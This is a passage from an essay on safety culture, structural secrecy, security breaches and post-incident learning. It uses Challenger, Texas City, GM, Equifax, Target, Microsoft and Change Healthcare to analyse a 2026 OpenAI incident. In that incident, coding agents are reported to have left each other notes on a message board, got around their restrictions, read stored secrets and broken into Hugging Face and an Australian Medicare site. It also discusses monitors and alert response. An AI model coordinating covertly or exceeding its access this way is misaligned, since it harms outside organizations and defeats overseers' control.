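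OpenAI's warnings between May and July 2026 provide a more specific test. They came within about six weeks, while more than four years separated the first burned O-ring from the loss of Challenger. Caution wears down with the number of times people proceed despite a warning and nothing bad happens, so the difference in time matters less than it seems. An AI developer can start thousands of agents in a week, but the public record shows only a few occasions when OpenAI staff saw the agents' behavior and testing continued or resumed.

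The June 27 decision to let the run continue resembles one turn of Vaughan's cycle, because responders looked into a warning and accepted it. The July 5 repairs also resemble NASA's fixes to the putty, because they dealt with the latest damage and left the cause in place. But unlike in Vaughan's cycle, the standard didn't grow looser each time. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board, which is a different problem from having grown used to it.

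Normalization may have started earlier, with the workarounds that OpenAI had found to be common among its coding agents by March. Staff who had seen many harmless workarounds could easily have assumed the message board was another. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing what the responders wrote on June 27. Vaughan's explanation fits if they gave earlier harmless cases as a reason to let the run continue, but not if they had never heard of any.

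## Safety culture and how warnings travel

People who notice a danger often can't stop the work themselves. Their warning may never reach someone who can, or that person may not understand what it means. This can happen even if nobody has grown used to the risk. Accident investigators often trace such failures to a weak safety culture.

### A term from Chernobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on that year's accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that make it an overriding priority to give nuclear safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance."

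The definition covers management as well as attitudes. The IAEA wanted clear reporting lines, enough experienced staff to avoid undue haste, and a separate safety unit reporting to senior managers. It also predicted that every organization would reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added questions for organizations to ask themselves.

Chernobyl shows why good attitudes toward safety aren't enough. The operators made their reactor dangerously unstable, but according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, nobody had told the plant's operating organization how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. More conscientious operators with the same information might have made the same mistake.

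*What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists several definitions of the term, including "the way we do things around here", and concludes that none is universal. The psychologist James Reason instead divided safety culture into five parts. *The case for change*, an article on the wellbeing of aviation workers, lists them as informed, reporting, learning, just and flexible cultures.

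A hospital can illustrate all five parts of a safety culture. A nurse who almost gives a patient the wrong drug tells someone (reporting). The hospital doesn't punish her for an honest slip, though it would if she had come to work drunk (just). It changes the drug labels that confused her (learning), and its managers know how often such slips happen (informed). In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, even if they are junior (flexible).

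The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organizations by how information moves through them. In his scheme, as described in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* (Geraghty), pathological organizations "shoot" messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train them. People in a pathological organization hide bad news or use it against rivals. In a bureaucratic one, they send it through the usual channels, where it may not reach other departments. In a generative one, they take it to whoever needs it.

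### Secrecy that nobody intends

Warnings can also fail to get through in an organization that treats messengers well. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* attributes NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings partly to "structural secrecy," the way an organization's divisions and reporting lines keep people from seeing what others know.

Structural secrecy can arise without anyone hiding anything, because specialists know their own part of the work and managers, who don't have time to read everything, rely on summaries. Suppose a warning has to pass through four people to reach someone who can stop a project, and each of them passes it on 80% of the time. It will arrive 41% of the time. If the danger becomes clear only when two separate warnings arrive, each through its own chain of four, both will arrive 17% of the time.

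Everyone in this example is fairly diligent. Replacing one of the four people with someone who passes on 90% of warnings raises the chance that a single warning arrives from 41% to only 46%, while removing two people from the chain raises it to 64%. Vaughan similarly argues that ethics training, punishment and forced resignations may be appropriate responses to accidents and misconduct, but that they leave in place the conditions that shaped people's decisions.

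### Texas City's reassuring injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raised the octane of gasoline. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which erupted from a vent stack. An idling truck ignited the vapor, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the liquid in the tower was normally six and a half feet deep. Twenty minutes before the explosion, it was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The level instrument was using a setting from data sheets that BP and the previous owner had probably not updated since 1975. One alarm had gone off early that morning, but a second alarm on the tower failed, as did one on the drum beneath the vent stack.

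BP had several cheap ways to catch the problem. The control system could have calculated how much liquid was in the tower from the flows in and out, but nobody had configured it to. Supervisors knew that the level instrument was faulty, yet signed off on equipment checks that nobody had done. The maintenance software let staff close a repair order without making the repair. Liquid levels had also usually been abnormally high in earlier startups, and BP had investigated none of them.

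BP's senior managers judged refinery safety mainly by injury rates, which mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

A hypothetical refinery shows how injuries can fall while the risk of a disaster rises. It has 100 minor injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people. Managers cut the minor injuries to 80 but neglect maintenance, which triples the chance of an explosion to 3%. The expected number of injuries still falls, from about 102 a year to 85. In 97 years out of 100 there is no explosion, and all the managers see is a 20% drop in injuries.

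OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had a similar blind spot. An investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said it focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

BP's reports also lost useful detail as they moved up the company. Staff combined the figures, so the reports to the head of the refining division no longer showed each refinery separately. If one refinery has 100 overdue inspections and four others have five each, the average is 24. An executive who sees only the average can't tell that one refinery is in serious trouble. Baker and colleagues thought BP's system probably led staff to underreport near misses.

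Structural secrecy explains only part of this failure, because some warnings reached senior executives. From 2002, BP commissioned audits that found serious problems at Texas City, and executives in London received the findings. The site's 2005 business plan listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put much of the blame on cost-cutting. In 1999 BP ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed spending, and Texas City then reduced the unit's control room operators from two to one. It later gave the remaining operator another unit to watch. A 2003 review recommended a second operator during startups, but the refinery never provided one. Baker and colleagues were more cautious. They had too little information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. BP funded their panel, but their finding is compatible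 with the Board's, because a company can cut budgets without asking how the cuts will affect safety.

### An ignition switch without an owner

General Motors failed to recognize a danger for years, partly because its engineers had misclassified it. Valukas (2014) explains in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that a single engineer approved an ignition switch that fell far below the company's specification. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and brakes, and prevented the airbags from inflating.

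The GM engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 knew about the stalls but didn't regard them as a safety problem, because they didn't realize that the airbags would fail too. Committees therefore debated whether each fix was worth its cost. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that these cost considerations "would have been immaterial" if GM had classified the problem correctly.

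In February 2005, GM told its dealers that customers should take unessential items off their key chains, but didn't notify the customers. A presentation the next day offered one of the committees two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM had deliberately filled this committee with engineers from different parts of the vehicle so that they would notice when a problem in one system affected another. In principle, this mix of engineers was a good defense against structural secrecy.

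No one on the committees was clearly responsible for the problem. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, cites Valukas's findings that "No single person owned any decision" and that meeting minutes were rare. Valukas also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing about it (The Vindicator, *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*).

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger version but kept the same part number. Investigators later couldn't understand why accident data changed so sharply between model years when the switch seemed identical. They could have found out by taking apart an old switch and a new one. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer did this in 2013, and GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

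GM's recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) reports at least 13 alleged deaths and says GM dismissed 15 employees after the investigation.

GM hired Valukas, and some critics thought he was too lenient with its leaders. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety accuses him of leaving out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, the company's structure explains less of the delay, because the people with authority already had reason to act. WSWS claims that GM designed its committees to shield executives from responsibility, but the passage it quotes shows only that it was hard to tell who was responsible.

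Some of the confusion also arose because the engineer falsely told GM's safety investigators that he had never changed the switch. A clearer reporting line wouldn't have corrected his statement, but comparing the old and new switches would have.

### What safety surveys can predict

If culture causes accidents, organizations with better cultures should have fewer of them. Researchers usually test this with surveys of safety climate, which ask employees, for example, whether their managers put safety ahead of the schedule. A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies, found that a better safety climate was associated with fewer accidents and injuries.

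A poor safety climate may lead to injuries, and injuries may also worsen the climate. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues compared studies that measured safety climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterward. Past injuries predicted an organization's climate better than climate predicted later injuries. A likely reason is that workers rate their managers' commitment to safety lower after seeing a colleague hurt.

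Even if climate scores really are related to injury rates, they may be of limited use for predicting them. A correlation of −0.3, for example, would mean that the scores account for only 9% of the variation in injury rates. These studies also mostly measure ordinary workplace injuries, the same kind of data that misled BP, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, a survey gave a better warning than the injury rate. A 2004 study of the refinery's safety culture found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among its staff. They also believed the company rewarded production and staying within budget above all else. This is only one case, and it is well known because of the explosion, but it suggests that companies should ask workers what they fear as well as count their injuries.

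Counts of reported errors are hard to interpret. When Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital departments, those with the most open nursing supervisors reported up to ten times as many errors as those with the most hierarchical ones. The open departments may have made no more mistakes than the others but reported more of them. Evidence on outcomes is mixed. A 1986 study suggested that better cooperation in intensive care units lowered patient deaths, but a follow-up didn't support this.

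### Attitudes, power and money

The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that talk of safety culture directs attention to workers' attitudes and away from who holds power and controls resources. The Texas City explosion supports her argument. By the day it happened, operators on the unit had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A better attitude toward safety wouldn't have made them less tired, and they didn't set the staffing budget.

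The objection applies more to the popular use of the term than to the IAEA's definition, which includes adequate staff and funding. But even the IAEA's definition can mislead if a company responds to an accident by training its workers without changing its budgets.

A lack of resources doesn't fully explain safety failures either. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares NASA's shuttle program with American air traffic control. Both were short of money for years and worked to tight schedules, but air traffic control largely kept its operations safe while NASA lost two shuttles. The comparison is imperfect because controllers direct standard aircraft and the shuttle was experimental, but it does show that an underfunded organization can stay fairly safe.

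Baker and colleagues found a very open and trusting environment at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but not at its Texas City refinery. Yet at all five of BP's American refineries, including Cherry Point, they found cases in which people tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Trust may help a warning reach a manager, but the manager still needs the time, money and willingness to act on it.

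### Who understood the message board at OpenAI

The leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know about the agents' message board or its significance, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that such behavior doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incidents. A security specialist looking at the board might have seen a misused server, while an alignment researcher might have seen models learning to get around their limits. GM's engineers made a similar mistake when they didn't classify stalling in a moving car as a safety problem.

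Structural secrecy is a good explanation for why the late-May sighting led to no action, if the team that saw the board worked far from the people who handled incidents. It is less convincing for the June 27 alert, because the on-call responders who found the board that day were apparently part of the same response operation as the leaders who didn't know about it on July 5.

Normalization is more plausible here, because two groups saw the board and let the work continue. Outsiders can't tell whether the responders failed to pass on what they had found or told someone who missed its importance. The flood of test data that Reuters' sources described would help explain why staff missed a signal, but not why they would set aside one they had found.

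OpenAI's remedies are mainly structural. It is writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and specifying which teams must take part in the response. It also plans to decide who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it. With the list, a responder no longer has to judge whether a message board is important. The list will be less useful when agents do something nobody thought to include.

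OpenAI could test its reporting lines with an inexpensive drill. A manager could arrange for one team to "discover" a staged message board, then time how long the news takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the run. The company already plans automated tests of its technical controls.

### Ways around a manager

Some industries give workers a channel that bypasses their employer. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending toward Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

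The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report close calls to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but doesn't run it, so people don't have to report them to the agency that could take away their licenses.

The system also offers limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their license, though it may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. This closely matches Reason's idea of a just culture.

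AI developers could use a similar system. An OpenAI employee who saw the message board in May could have sent a short report to an outside body, which could have warned every developer that agents were leaving each other notes. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, though. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but perhaps a dozen people work on a particular AI evaluation, and a useful description of it might identify the author and reveal a trade secret.

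Whistleblower laws make it illegal to punish someone for making a report, though they don't keep the report confidential. Many of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, which is a problem in AI because a developer can do something dangerous without breaking a law.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of this gap. It protects employees of advanced AI developers who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

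The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who noticed the message board might not qualify. Unless the company has broken the law itself, the employee must also reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In late May, an employee who had seen agents asking each other for missing files would have had trouble meeting that standard.

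## Basic security controls left off, and how breaches come to light

Computer break-ins are easier to compare with one another than shuttle and refinery disasters, because large companies use much the same protections and often leave them off in similar ways. This makes it easier to tell whether an explanation that fits one case also fits others. Official inquiries have closely examined four break-ins, at the credit bureau Equifax, the retailer Target, Microsoft, and Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims.

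### Equifax's expired certificate

Between May and July 2017, attackers broke into Equifax's systems and accessed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. They got in through a web server running out-of-date software, although a patch had been available since March.

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. To read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a small file that expires on a set date. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. Fortune (2018) reports that the attackers made 9,000 database queries and went unnoticed for 76 days.

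Investigators disagree about how long the device had failed to inspect traffic. SecurityWeek, citing GAO, reports that its certificate expired 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months. On either count, inspection was off for the whole attack. An administrator making routine checks eventually found the fault and, as a result, the intruders.

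Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. A commercial certificate usually costs a few hundred dollars a year at most. At $500 each, renewing 300 would have cost $150,000. The year after the breach, Equifax budgeted an extra $200 million for security and technology.

The House committee's staff blamed Equifax's 300 lapsed certificates on unclear lines of authority, which left a gap between the people who wrote the company's security policies and the people who ran its systems. One forgetful employee is unlikely to explain so many lapses. Responsibility was also unclear at GM, where many people dealt with the ignition switch but none was responsible for it.

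### Target's alerts

Target's detection system was working when attackers broke into its network in November 2013. The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target finished its own investigation.

The attackers entered Target's network on November 12 with a login they had apparently stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By November 30 they had infected most of Target's checkout terminals and were installing software to send the stolen card data out. Target's detection system raised an urgent alert then, and more around December 2, when the attackers updated the software and data began to leave. If Target had acted on the first alert, it might have stopped the theft before any card numbers got out. Target says it learned of the breach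 on December 12, from the Justice Department. The thieves took data on about 40 million payment cards, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The detection system could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Most of the product's other customers reportedly did the same, because the function sometimes blocked legitimate email and web traffic.

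The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought Target's security team might have taken it for a false alarm. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified that the team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity, according to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*. If that included these alerts, the team misjudged them, much as OpenAI's responders seem to have misjudged what they found on June 27. How unreasonable Target's mistake would have been depends on how many other alerts the team was getting, which the committee's staff did not establish. At Neiman Marcus, another retailer hacked in 2013, staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false.

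### Microsoft's old key

Microsoft's email service lets in anyone with a digital pass signed with one of the company's secret keys. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began forging passes with a stolen key. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and over 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and industry experts, found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It had automated key replacement for business accounts but never finished doing so for consumer accounts, and no alarm warned staff when a key was too old. A separate flaw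 let the consumer key open business and government mailboxes.

An alarm for old keys would have been trivial to build, since it only has to compare two dates. But once it went off, someone would have had to replace the key and risk another outage, or finish automating the replacements, which was a substantial engineering project. Stopping the replacements after the outage was defensible, but less so once the pause had lasted two years.

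The Cyber Safety Review Board also compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. This makes the board's criticism less open to the charge of hindsight than that of most accident reports, because companies in the same business had found such controls practical. Google, though, had overhauled its system after hackers broke into it in 2009.

The State Department found the intrusion in mid-June through a rule its security staff had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the next day. Because they had written the rule, they presumably understood what an alert might mean, whereas Target's staff received a generic label from another company's product.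 This is only one comparison, but it suggests that staff can tolerate some false alarms if they understand the alerts.

The Big Yellow Taxi check depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium license, so customers on cheaper plans could not have run it. Microsoft was charging extra for information that could expose failures in its own service. CIO Dive reports that in July 2023, the month Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, it offered the enhanced logs for free after criticism from lawmakers. The logs are still useful only to customers who write rules for them and respond to the alerts.

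### Change Healthcare's missing login step

On February 12, 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the attackers moved through the company's systems, copied data, and locked the systems with ransomware nine days after breaking in (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). Witty decided to pay the ransom.

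UnitedHealth's policy already required the second login step on "externally facing systems", according to a statement by Witty quoted in a letter from the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. The Record reports that Witty said the company had waived this policy for servers running older software. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Report on Patient Privacy (2024), complained that UnitedHealth had left the gap open "two years into the acquisition". The purchase had closed in October 2022, about 16 months before the attack, but that was still ample time to protect a portal.

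Multi-factor authentication typically costs a few dollars per user per month, so at $5 a month, covering 10,000 users would cost $600,000 a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* puts UnitedHealth's own 2024 losses from the attack at $3.09 billion. At that price, the control would have paid for itself if it prevented one such attack in 5,000 years. Some of the old servers might have needed replacing first, but even a $30 million bill for that would have been about 1% of the loss.

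UnitedHealth's managers must have known that attacks were common. Witty testified that the company repelled an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year.

### Why the controls were missing

| Company | Missing control | Rough cost | How long it was missing | Time from break-in to discovery | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Valid certificate for traffic inspection | A few hundred dollars a year | At least 10 months | 76 days | Its own staff |
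| Target | Effective response to alerts | Staff time | 12 days | 30 days | US Justice Department |
| Microsoft | Replacement of old keys, or an alarm for them | Little for the alarm, more for automation | Over two years | At least a month | State Department, a customer |
| Change Healthcare | Second login step | A few dollars per user per month, plus any server upgrades | About 16 months under UnitedHealth | 9 days | The attackers announced themselves |

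The price of the controls does not explain these failures well. Equifax and Target had already bought their detection systems, Microsoft had automated key replacement elsewhere, and UnitedHealth's policy required the second login step.

Old systems are a better explanation for three of the four. The House committee described Equifax's systems as complex and antiquated, Microsoft had designed its consumer login system more than 20 years earlier, and UnitedHealth's waiver covered older software. A control that is cheap on a new system can be expensive on an old one, so a company makes an exception until it can upgrade. The exception is often reasonable at first, but the team that asked for it has little reason to bring it up again, and an attacker needs only one unprotected system. A company could, at modest cost, give every exception an expiry date and require an executive to sign each renewal.

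Normalization of deviance fits these cases less well. Microsoft's key kept aging without visible harm, which may have made the pause feel safe, but the Cyber Safety Review Board didn't describe engineers repeatedly analyzing the danger and accepting more of it. Equifax staff apparently didn't know that the inspection had stopped, so they can't have grown comfortable with it.

Like the accident studies, these four cases leave out the companies whose expired certificates and unprotected portals no attacker ever used.

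### Who finds the intruder

In three of the four cases, the company learned of the attack from someone outside. This is common. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that more than half of the organizations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 first heard about them from outsiders, including attackers demanding a ransom. The median intruder had been inside for less than two weeks.

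That short stay is weak evidence of good detection, because criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves to collect it. Change Healthcare learned of its attack after nine days, the shortest time among the four companies, but the attackers chose the date. Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and the group that stole Microsoft's key had been inside the company's corporate network for months in 2021.

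Victims may also distrust an outsider's warning. After the Microsoft intrusion, some mistook the official notifications for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email looked fraudulent, so he changed his password without using its link. He learned only later, from the FBI, that hackers had been in his account.

### What a company gains by keeping quiet

Laws in many places require companies to report certain breaches, but managers often have some choice about what to announce and when. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with ones they withheld and outsiders later revealed. On average, share prices fell by a few percent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, and by much less after a voluntary disclosure. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the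 more serious attacks.

The difference isn't necessarily all a penalty for secrecy, because companies may withhold their worst attacks, which would have hurt the share price more even with prompt disclosure. The study also can't include attacks that companies managed to keep secret.

Companies that do announce a breach can choose when to announce it. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found that companies tended to announce breaches on days when other news was likely to occupy investors, and that the market reacted less on those days.

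Microsoft disclosed its intrusion fairly quickly but was slow to correct a mistake about it. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. Soon afterwards it realized that it had no evidence for a central part of this explanation. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and closed the hole, even though it did not know how the key had been stolen.

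These findings suggest that a company may have little to gain from looking hard for intruders. Suppose that a breach costs a company $10 million in market value if the company finds and announces it, and $30 million if an outsider reveals it later. If outsiders reveal one in four of the breaches that the company misses, the expected cost of not looking is $7.5 million per breach. The company is then $2.5 million better off not looking, and it also saves the price of monitoring. Even if monitoring were free, looking would be worthwhile only if outsiders revealed more than one in three.

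Nobody knows what proportion of missed breaches outsiders reveal, and we can't infer it from Mandiant's figure, which covers only breaches that somebody has discovered. The example also leaves out the damage that early detection prevents. If catching the intruder early saved the company another $5 million, looking for intruders would pay even when outsiders revealed only one missed breach in four. The company would save less if its customers bore most of the damage.

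The argument applies more to detection than to prevention. The login step missing from Change Healthcare's portal would have kept these attackers from getting in there, leaving nothing to announce, and UnitedHealth's own loss was thousands of times the step's likely yearly cost. Much of the harm fell on others. The attack exposed the data of 192.7 million people, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*, and disrupted payments to health care providers, to whom UnitedHealth lent about $9 billion. But even a manager who counted only the company's money would have protected the portal, so the failure must lie partly in how the company made and reviewed exceptions.

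None of the four inquiries found a company that had deliberately avoided looking for intruders. Weak incentives more plausibly lead companies to neglect the upkeep of their detection systems. Buying a system satisfies customers and auditors, and the company then has little reason to check whether it still works. Outside certification doesn't necessarily help. Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before the break-in.

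A simple remedy is to send a harmless simulated attack past the detection system every month and see whether anyone responds. If Equifax had done this with encrypted traffic, it would probably have discovered its expired certificate before the attackers arrived.

### When the intruder is the company's own system

OpenAI's July 2026 incident fits the pattern of outsiders noticing first. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. Like these companies, OpenAI was missing a control that it already used elsewhere, in its case a monitor.

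OpenAI's case differs from those of Equifax and Target in an important way, because they were the victims of the intruders they missed, while OpenAI was running the intruder. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but it couldn't tell whose model was responsible. An AI developer that doesn't search its own records may therefore escape blame even when the victim discovers the attack. Some victims don't discover it on their own. Services Australia apparently learned that an agent had broken into its Medicare site only when it read OpenAI's email 12 weeks later. Agents also don't send ransom notes, so developers lack one of the most common ways companies find out about a breach.

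In terms of the earlier example, outsiders may trace fewer than one in three of these attacks to the developer. That weakens the developer's selfish reason to look for them, but its other reasons remain, such as learning that its models are cheating. OpenAI did publish many incidents that outsiders might never have traced to it, but mostly after the Hugging Face attack had become public.

AI developers are also much better placed than ordinary victims to find the intruder. OpenAI already had records of its agents' commands and written reasoning. Microsoft, by contrast, didn't have the logs to establish how hackers had stolen its key. Target's attackers disguised their software as a legitimate product and sent data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., probably to hide it among the day's normal traffic.

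## What changes after a public incident, and for how long

By early July 2026, OpenAI's staff had seen several signs that agents were getting around their restrictions, but the tests continued. On July 21 the company told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within four weeks it had expanded its monitoring, paused part of its training and set deadlines for answering alerts. New information explains only part of this change, because some employees had known about the agents' message board since late May.

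### Why publicity moves an organization

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change public policy. He used the term "focusing events" for sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or show that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil spill legislation for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

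The timing matters because whoever hears about a problem first usually decides what kind of problem it is. While only OpenAI's staff knew about the message board, they could treat it as a curiosity or a server fault, and nobody was responsible for it. After July 21, customers and reporters had their own descriptions of what the agents had done, so somebody had to take responsibility and answer them. By August 18, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was briefing reporters on the new safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

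A public incident also makes the loss easier to imagine. Before July, anyone asking for a monitor on ExploitGym would have had to describe an attack that had never happened.

Publicity can make a check worth running even if the risk stays the same. In the earlier example, a company that expected to bear 10% of the loss gained $1 million a year from a $2 million monitor. If publicity raised its share of the next loss to 40%, because customers would leave and a court would ask why it had ignored the first incident, the monitor would be worth $4 million a year to it. A private warning may raise the company's estimate of the risk but does little to change its share of the loss.

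Employees can gain influence too. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a possible joint safety pause by OpenAI and rival developers. This followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Birkland found that attention often isn't enough unless people are ready to use it. Oil spills produced more political action than hurricanes partly because environmental groups were already pressing for new rules. OpenAI likewise already had a working monitor for its coding agents, and it writes in its technical report that many of the alignment methods it then applied more widely had been in development well before the attack. A company without a monitor to extend could hardly have changed so much in four weeks.

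OpenAI told reporters that the reforms were part of a general tightening of standards as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach. Some of the dates support this. The company cut its Astra-class computing allocation by 59.2%, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026), after imposing restrictions on August 7 because of Astra's hacking ability. But OpenAI had already stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack must account for some of the change.

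The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of a severe failure. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and announced it the next day, so nobody knows what it would have done if the attack had stayed secret. The Medicare breach is a rough comparison because only OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell the Australian agency, even though it was in the middle of its reforms.

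### Learning and forgetting

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the record of orbital rocket launches to test whether organizations learn more from failure or from success. They related the outcome of each launch to the number of successes and failures the organization had already had. Past failures improved later launches more than past successes did, and the benefit of failures faded more slowly.

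*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), by Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder, argues that studies like this one, which relate results to running totals of past failures, can find learning where there is none. Among organizations that launched twice and failed once, for example, any that failed first must have succeeded second, even if they learned nothing. The finding about rockets is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

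Rockets are also a favorable case for learning from failure, because a launch failure is usually obvious within minutes. An AI developer can learn only from the failures it notices, and OpenAI noticed several of its agents' break-ins months after they happened.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that drug companies alternate between learning about safety and forgetting what they learned. After a serious error, a company focuses on safety, but its attention gradually shifts back to other goals and it becomes more prone to another serious error. NASA's loss of Columbia 17 years after Challenger looks like a slow version of the same cycle.

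A company that gradually forgets the lessons of an accident can lose much of the safety it gained. Suppose its chance of a serious accident is 2% in the first year after an accident and rises by two percentage points each year until the next one. It then has about a 53% chance of another accident within eight years, compared with about 15% if the risk had stayed at 2%.

OpenAI's reforms are less than five months old, so it is too soon to expect the company to have forgotten much. The first signs would probably be small, such as more runs exempt from monitoring, a higher threshold for alerts, or slower responses when the system pages someone at night.

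### How far OpenAI's fixes went beyond the last failure

OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 dealt mainly with the routes it had just found. The August reforms were broader, covering training, evaluations, alerts, and the response to alerts.

On July 19, OpenAI took hours after the first alert to begin stopping the runs. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run would probably continue for about an hour after detection. At their average pace on July 19, the agents would have read about 170 stored secrets in that time. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

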